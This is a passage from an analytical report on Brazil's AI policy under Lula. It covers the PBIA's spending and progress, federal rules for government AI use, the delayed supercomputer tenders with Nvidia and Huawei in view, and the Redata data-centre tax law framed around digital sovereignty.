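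The rapporteur, Senator Marcos Pontes, belongs to Bolsonaro's party and was the science minister when the MCTI issued the EBIA, so he was comparing a strategy from his own time in office with a political opponent's plan. The evaluation does not look partisan, since it criticises both documents and repeatedly says that the PBIA improved on the EBIA, particularly in its diagnosis of Brazil's problems. Its criticism that targets are missing is fair to the final text but too strong for the policy as a whole, because the MCTI had shown many of the targets in its presentations.

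The committee sent Lula six recommendations, including a public dashboard of indicators, stable funding for the research centres, rules on auditing algorithms and a permanent interministerial body to coordinate AI policy. The government proposed such a body, the CBIA, in the same month. The evaluation discusses only Bill 2338, so it does not address whether the body that coordinates investment should also guide the regulators.

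### Money spent and actions started

By August 2025, 31% of the plan's actions had begun or were complete, according to Valadares, and the government planned to launch another 48% before the end of the year. The 31% figure does not separate completed actions from those still under way.

Loans moved fastest. Finep had paid out R$5.7 billion in credit to 787 AI projects, about 45% of the plan's lending. Valadares gives no starting date for this sum, so it may include loans that companies would have received anyway. Some of the grants may also have been awarded without the plan. The research council CNPq had supported 808 AI projects with R$125 million, but through two calls for proposals open to all fields, not through calls for the PBIA.

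The work designed specifically for the plan was progressing more slowly. Finep had committed R$74.7 million to 25 AI projects for public bodies and paid out R$40.5 million. One of them, for a hospital in Porto Alegre, ranks chest X-rays so that doctors see the most urgent cases first. The Portuguese language models, the national software for AI and the two networks of experts were still waiting for the FNDCT's annual investment plan. Under the fifth axis, the government had launched the observatory and published a guide to generative AI for public servants.

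These figures predate the investment package of August 2026 and are hard to check. In December 2025 the Senate's evaluators found no published table of the government's authorised and actual spending on the policy each year, and no public dashboard that connected spending with results. Even the total varied, since Valadares's slides gave R$23.03 billion for 2024–2028 on one page and R$23.23 billion for 2025–2029 on another.

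The plan aimed to train 115,000 public servants by 2026, and in 2025 the count was 12,000. In November 2026 Esther Dweck, the MGI minister, said that more than 250,000 had taken part in AI courses. If these figures use the same definition, the government has reached more than twice its target. Queiroz (2026), in *Governo já opera mais de 300 sistemas de IA*, adds that Dweck did not say how many of them had learned to audit algorithms or supervise automated decisions, skills that regulation would require.

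### Rules for the government's own AI

The government's use of AI has grown faster than its rules for using it. On 23 November 2026, Dweck said that 78 federal bodies were running more than 300 AI systems, up from 182 in 2025, and developing another 600. In the 2025 survey, only 44 bodies had their own AI guidelines.

According to Queiroz, the government also has two new services ready that will let people change official records through a chatbot, and is waiting to launch them with Lula. Dweck said the government had trained its chatbots to work "without any error" but gave no accuracy figures. A mistake by the new chatbots could alter a person's registration or application, rather than just misinform them as it would now.

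These systems are subject to the LGPD and information-security rules, which cover public bodies. In April 2026 the MGI also adopted an AI governance policy for the ministry itself, through Ordinance 3.485/2026, but a general policy for the whole federal executive was still in preparation in late November. Dweck said the general policy would cover risk assessment and the sharing of systems between bodies, and would organise the work of the government's AI Core, a group under the PBIA that the MGI's Digital Government Secretariat coordinates. She did not say whether risk assessments would be compulsory, whether the policy would apply to systems already in use, or what would happen to a body that ignored it.

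Dweck recalled that when Lula received the PBIA, he complained that each part of government treated its data as its own, and he asked for a single "database of Brazil". The MGI now uses that phrase for the plan's national data infrastructure. Dweck also admitted that the government still has no full catalogue of its data, which makes it harder to know what data an AI system was trained on.

A day after Dweck's speech, Nogueira's *CGU cobra regras obrigatórias e transparência para uso de inteligência artificial* (2026) reported on an audit by the comptroller-general's office (CGU), the executive's internal auditor. The CGU had found the rules on AI weak and fragmented between public bodies, and called for binding rules and more transparency. The Digital Government Secretariat replied that it was already preparing a unified policy. The federal audit court (TCU), which assists Congress, was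 working on the same problem across all branches of government. According to Jornal de Brasília's *TCU reúne Três Poderes para fechar regras de uso da IA* (2026), the TCU called the three branches to a meeting in Brasília that was expected to produce a national commitment on ethical limits and data protection.

On 4 December, without waiting for the general policy, the CGU published an ordinance with binding rules for its own AI, which *CGU institui política de IA e preserva propriedade das soluções tecnológicas* (Queiroz, 2026) describes in detail. Staff must review what a system produces, with more care where the risk is greater. They remain personally responsible for their decisions and must give their own reasons for them. Systems already in use or under development have 180 days to comply. The CGU's rules are therefore compulsory and apply to existing systems, two points that Dweck had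 left open for the rest of the executive.

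## The supercomputer, data-centre tax breaks and the argument over sovereignty

Lula's government defends its largest AI investments on the grounds of digital sovereignty, a country's ability to control the data, computing power and technology it depends on. Officials use the term for different policies. Some want Brazil to own its computers, data and language models, while others want foreign companies to build data centres in Brazil so that the processing at least happens there. The government also wants to buy from both the United States and China, so that neither can cut Brazil off.

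On 11 August 2026, Lula told a meeting on digital sovereignty that Brazil was ready "not to compete with China or the United States, but to compete with ourselves" (Abrão, 2026, *Lula defende soberania digital e diz que Brasil está pronto*). He sounded more ambitious nine days later, when he put the American share of AI at 65% and the Chinese share at 15% or 20%, and declared that Brazil would enter the market too (Diário de Notícias, *Brasil anuncia pacote de 375 milhões para desenvolver IA e supercomputador*).

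### What the plan's money would buy

Johansson Neto, Farias da Costa and Gaspar (2024), in *Brazil’s Artificial Intelligence Plan (PBIA) of 2024*, tested the plan against Belli's definition of AI sovereignty, which is the capacity to understand and develop AI systems while keeping control over them, broken down into eight components. They assigned each of the plan's 54 longer-term actions to the component closest to the action's main objective, then added up the planned money.

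| Component | Planned money | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | R$11.3 billion | 46% |
| Data | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Computing capacity | R$4.8 billion | 20% |
| Education | R$2.8 billion | 11% |
| Electricity | R$500 million | 2% |
| Cybersecurity | R$185 million | 1% |
| Connectivity | no action | – |
| Regulation | no action | – |

These amounts add up to about R$24.4 billion, but the study gives the total for the 54 actions as R$22.5 billion, so the shares are approximate. The small share for electricity is not a concern because Brazil already has plenty of clean power, as Johansson Neto and colleagues point out.

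Algorithms rank first only because of a single entry, the R$9.1 billion that the plan directs to AI projects in industry. Without it, algorithms would fall to R$2.2 billion, behind education. A factory could use one of these loans to install a foreign company's model, which might make the factory more productive without giving Brazil more control over the technology. Johansson Neto and colleagues expect most of the money for algorithms to go to established industries, and doubt that it can do much by itself to reduce the country's digital dependence.

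They also found no action mainly about regulation, which is a strict reading, since one of the plan's axes has that name.

### The supercomputer

The 2024 plan set aside R$1.8 billion to upgrade Santos Dumont, Brazil's most powerful supercomputer, so that it ranked among the world's top five. On 12 August 2026, Jornal de Brasília's *Lula muda planos e deve gastar R$ 2 bi em dois supercomputadores* (2026) reported that Lula was likely to buy two AI supercomputers instead, one American and one Chinese. He announced both projects on 20 August in the north-eastern state of Rio Grande do Norte.

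Rio Grande do Norte will host a new supercomputer, which the government will buy by public tender. It should reach 7,200 petaflops, or 7.2 quintillion operations per second, compared with 27 petaflops for the Santos Dumont supercomputer, according to Vilela (2026), in *RN vai abrigar supercomputador brasileiro de Inteligência Artificial*. The two figures may not be comparable, because manufacturers usually quote the speed of AI machines for less precise arithmetic than scientific computing needs. Companies, universities and public bodies would share the machine. Luciana Santos, the science minister, said that 60% of Brazil's processing takes place abroad and that the new machine would be among the ten most powerful in the world. The earlier target was the top five.

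The Chinese project is a supercomputing centre in Rio de Janeiro, which the national research network RNP will develop with Huawei and iFlytek. It will cost R$1.276 billion over five years and should start in July 2027. Its main purpose is to develop large language models, including a national one.

Ayres reported for Reuters that the government put the whole package at about R$2.3 billion. Other reports gave R$2.2 billion, and Jornal de Brasília's *Governo anuncia R$ 2,5 bi para IA, com supercomputador no RN* (2026) gave R$2.5 billion. The tender's R$959 million and the Rio project's R$1.276 billion add up to R$2.24 billion, so the two lower figures probably differ only in rounding. The highest may also include chip development. At the same time, the government announced that the Federal University of Minas Gerais would run the algorithmic transparency centre promised in the plan's fifth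 axis.

Officials told Ayres anonymously that they expected the American chipmaker Nvidia to win the tender, and Santos had already told *Folha de S.Paulo* the same. Their expectation may only reflect Nvidia's strength in a market with few suppliers of this size. But a minister was careless to name the likely winner before anyone had opened the bids, because it gives other companies a reason not to take part.

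### Why the purchase slipped to 2027

FACC, a foundation that supports scientific computing, is running the tender for the national scientific computing laboratory. It first moved the session for bids from 8 October to 4 November, after the presidential runoff. Queiroz (2026), in *Compra de supercomputador é adiada e pode avançar durante transição de governo*, found nothing in the documents to suggest an electoral motive, but they do show that FACC had changed the rules substantially. The original rules gave technical quality 70% of the score and price 30%. A correction kept the 70%, gave 20% to production in Brazil, cut price to 10% and altered the performance tests.

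On 29 October FACC cancelled the new session too and ordered a consolidated version of the technical specifications. *Supercomputador de R$ 1 bilhão da IA brasileira pode ficar para 2027* (Queiroz, 2026) shows that the documents contradicted each other on several points. The technical terms required a supplier guarantee of at least 10% of the contract's value, but the draft contract required only 5%, a difference of almost R$48 million. Suppliers could take up to 520 days to deliver but would lose points after 360, and the correction left it unclear how FACC would score offers in between. The text also still contained the original formulas, which gave price a 30% weight. A losing bidder could have used any of these contradictions to challenge the result, so FACC was probably right to stop, though it should have found the contradictions before it published the tender.

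Bidders will have 35 working days once FACC republishes the documents. Even if it had republished them on 4 November, the deadline would have fallen around Christmas Eve, so the choice of supplier has almost certainly moved to 2027. The government had hoped to have the machine running by the end of 2027. Delivery in 2028 now looks more likely, and Queiroz thinks it could slip to 2029. The election removed one uncertainty, because the programme of Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, did not indicate whether he would continue with the purchase.

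### How much control the tender would buy

The tender documents give technological sovereignty as a central reason for the purchase. However, the new points for national production depend on the Basic Production Process (PPB), a set of manufacturing steps that a company carries out in Brazil. A supplier could meet it with servers built in Brazil using imported accelerators, the specialised chips that perform most AI computation. This would bring some industrial activity to Brazil, but foreign companies would still design and control the most important component.

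Other conditions could do more for Brazil's autonomy, because skills and software will still be useful when the hardware is obsolete. The supplier must work with research institutions, contribute to a national set of AI software and help to train Brazilian specialists, with a target of 5,000 in five years. The ban on consortia may undermine these aims by stopping a foreign manufacturer and a Brazilian software company from bidding together.

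Until the machine is ready, the supplier must provide temporary capacity equal to at least 5% of the accelerators and storage on offer, which it may provide remotely, including through a cloud service. The documents do not clearly require those servers to be in Brazil, so Brazilian researchers could start by processing their data abroad, a practice Santos wants the machine to reduce. FACC could settle this by adding a sentence when it republishes the tender.

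### Redata, the tax breaks for data centres

Lula signed Redata into law as Law 15.504, which the official gazette published on 16 September 2026. The government first created the scheme in 2025 through a provisional measure, which takes effect immediately but expires unless Congress approves it. Congress let the measure expire, so José Guimarães, then the government's leader in the Chamber, put its content into a new bill.

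The law suspends import duty, the tax on industrial products and the PIS/Cofins social contributions for five years on equipment bought by data-centre companies. The government expects to lose R$5.2 billion in revenue in 2026 and R$1 billion in each of the next two years, or R$7.2 billion in all, according to Senado Notícias' *Sancionada lei de incentivo para a instalação de data centers* (2026). The loss in 2026 will probably be smaller, because the measure became law in mid-September.

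The full sum is not far below the R$8.47 billion in grants and budget money planned under the PBIA over five years. The comparison is rough, because the government loses nothing on a data centre that a company would not have built without the tax break. But it suggests that attracting private data centres is at least as high a priority as building public capacity.

In return, companies must run their data centres on renewable or low-emission energy. The law penalises those that do not comply, as Senado Notícias' *Lei de incentivo à instalação de data centers é sancionada* (2026) reported. The 2025 provisional measure also required companies to invest 2% of the value of their purchases in research and development and reserve at least 10% of their capacity for the Brazilian market, according to Particle.news' *Lula Signs Redata, a Tax-Incentive Regime to Attract Data Centers to Brazil*. They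 could therefore sell up to 90% of their capacity abroad.

The Finance Ministry prepared the case for the scheme. In February, the revenue service's research centre, CETAD (2026), based its assessment of the scheme's effect on the budget on the ministry's opinion of the bill's merits. It noted that the scheme now covered AI data centres as well as traditional ones.

The Senate changed two phrases that could matter a good deal. The Chamber had limited import-duty relief to equipment with no "national similar". The Senate changed this to "no equivalent national production", and replaced "clean" energy with "low-emission" energy. Senator Cid Gomes, the Senate's rapporteur for Redata, treated both as changes of wording, so the bill did not have to go back to the Chamber. Queiroz (2026), in *Redata vai à sanção com mudanças que abrem disputas sobre importações*, points out that the Senate's procedural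 staff had doubts about this. The government must define both terms in regulations. Local manufacturers will get little protection if, for instance, a Brazilian server counts as equivalent only when it matches the performance of an imported one. Gomes did not accept an amendment on natural gas, but another senator, Eduardo Braga, mentioned hydrocarbons in the debate on which energy sources might qualify.

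### Who gains from hosting

Brasscom, which represents technology companies, argues that taxes made digital infrastructure up to 30% more expensive in Brazil than the international average. It adds that the country's deficit in computing and information services reached US$7.9 billion in 2025 and US$4.8 billion in the first half of 2026. Brasscom thinks Brazil could host some of the computing power it imports. Queiroz finds this paradoxical because Brazil may have to import most of the servers and accelerators to import fewer services.

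The exchange may still be worthwhile, because Brazilian courts and inspectors can reach a data centre in Brazil more easily than one in Virginia. But the owner would still decide whom to serve and at what price, so the benefit for sovereignty is limited unless the law reserves a useful amount of capacity for Brazilian users.

In *O Redata avançou e a sociedade ficou de fora*, Cruz and Dias (2026) urged Lula not to sign the bill, arguing that data centres do not necessarily lead to local technological development. This is a good objection to presenting Redata as a technology policy, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that Redata will bring investment. If the government relied on that claim, it would have to show that the investment is worth the lost revenue.

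Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the Chamber's rapporteur for the AI bill, was also its rapporteur for Redata. Prado (2026) reports in *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* that he also visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip, and that people in the Chamber describe him as working to weaken the digital competition bill. Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, said this combination made it hard not to suspect that the deputy was serving the industry's interests.

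Redata is poor evidence for that suspicion. The government proposed it, a member of Lula's party filed the bill, and the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, chose the rapporteur. The deputy's support for more flexible AI rules is more relevant, but many people without ties to technology companies agree. The claim about the competition bill would be the most serious if true, but it rests on unnamed sources, and the Chamber has since passed that bill. Ribeiro's report on the AI bill should be better evidence, especially if it weakens the duties of companies that benefit from Redata.

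### Buying from both sides, and building at home

Ayres reported that the government described the August package as a strategy "not to depend on a single company, technology or country". This is a realistic aim for a country that cannot yet make advanced AI chips. China is Brazil's largest trading partner, while the United States is its largest foreign investor and recently put extra tariffs on Brazilian goods. With two suppliers, Brazil would keep some computing power if either government restricted exports.

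However, the protection would be partial, because each machine would still need parts and support from its own supplier. Nvidia's and Huawei's chips also run on different software, so researchers could not simply move a model from one to the other. Because the tender has been delayed, the Chinese project could start in July 2027, months before the other machine arrives. Brazil also signed the founding document of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026. If the tender slips further, the strategy may look less balanced than the government intended.

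National control of the chips themselves is a much longer project. The MCTI is backing work on RISC-V, an open chip architecture that Brazil could use without depending on a proprietary one. The Eldorado Institute in Campinas will lead the work with partners in Barcelona, and the ministry expects development to take 10 to 15 years. The Defence Ministry also wants its own AI capabilities and less dependence on foreign suppliers, but its new policy includes no cost estimate, according to *Defesa cria IA militar e busca recursos em fundo bilionário da Ciência* (Queiroz, 2026). Military AI projects already draw on the FNDCT, which is also paying for the supercomputer.

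The meaning of sovereignty is least settled for the planned "Brazilian cloud". On 20 August the MGI, the industrial development agency ABDI, BNDES and Serpro agreed to design a national service for storing and processing data, which the government wants to run as a public-private partnership. The government says the project would reduce reliance on large foreign providers and encourage Brazilian companies, but the private partner could still build the service on foreign technology.

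That could still serve the purpose. If Serpro ran the servers in Brazil and alone held the encryption keys, a foreign supplier would find it much harder to read the government's data or hand it to another state. But the supplier could raise its prices or stop updating the software, so the contract would need to let Serpro move the data and services to another supplier without the original supplier's help.
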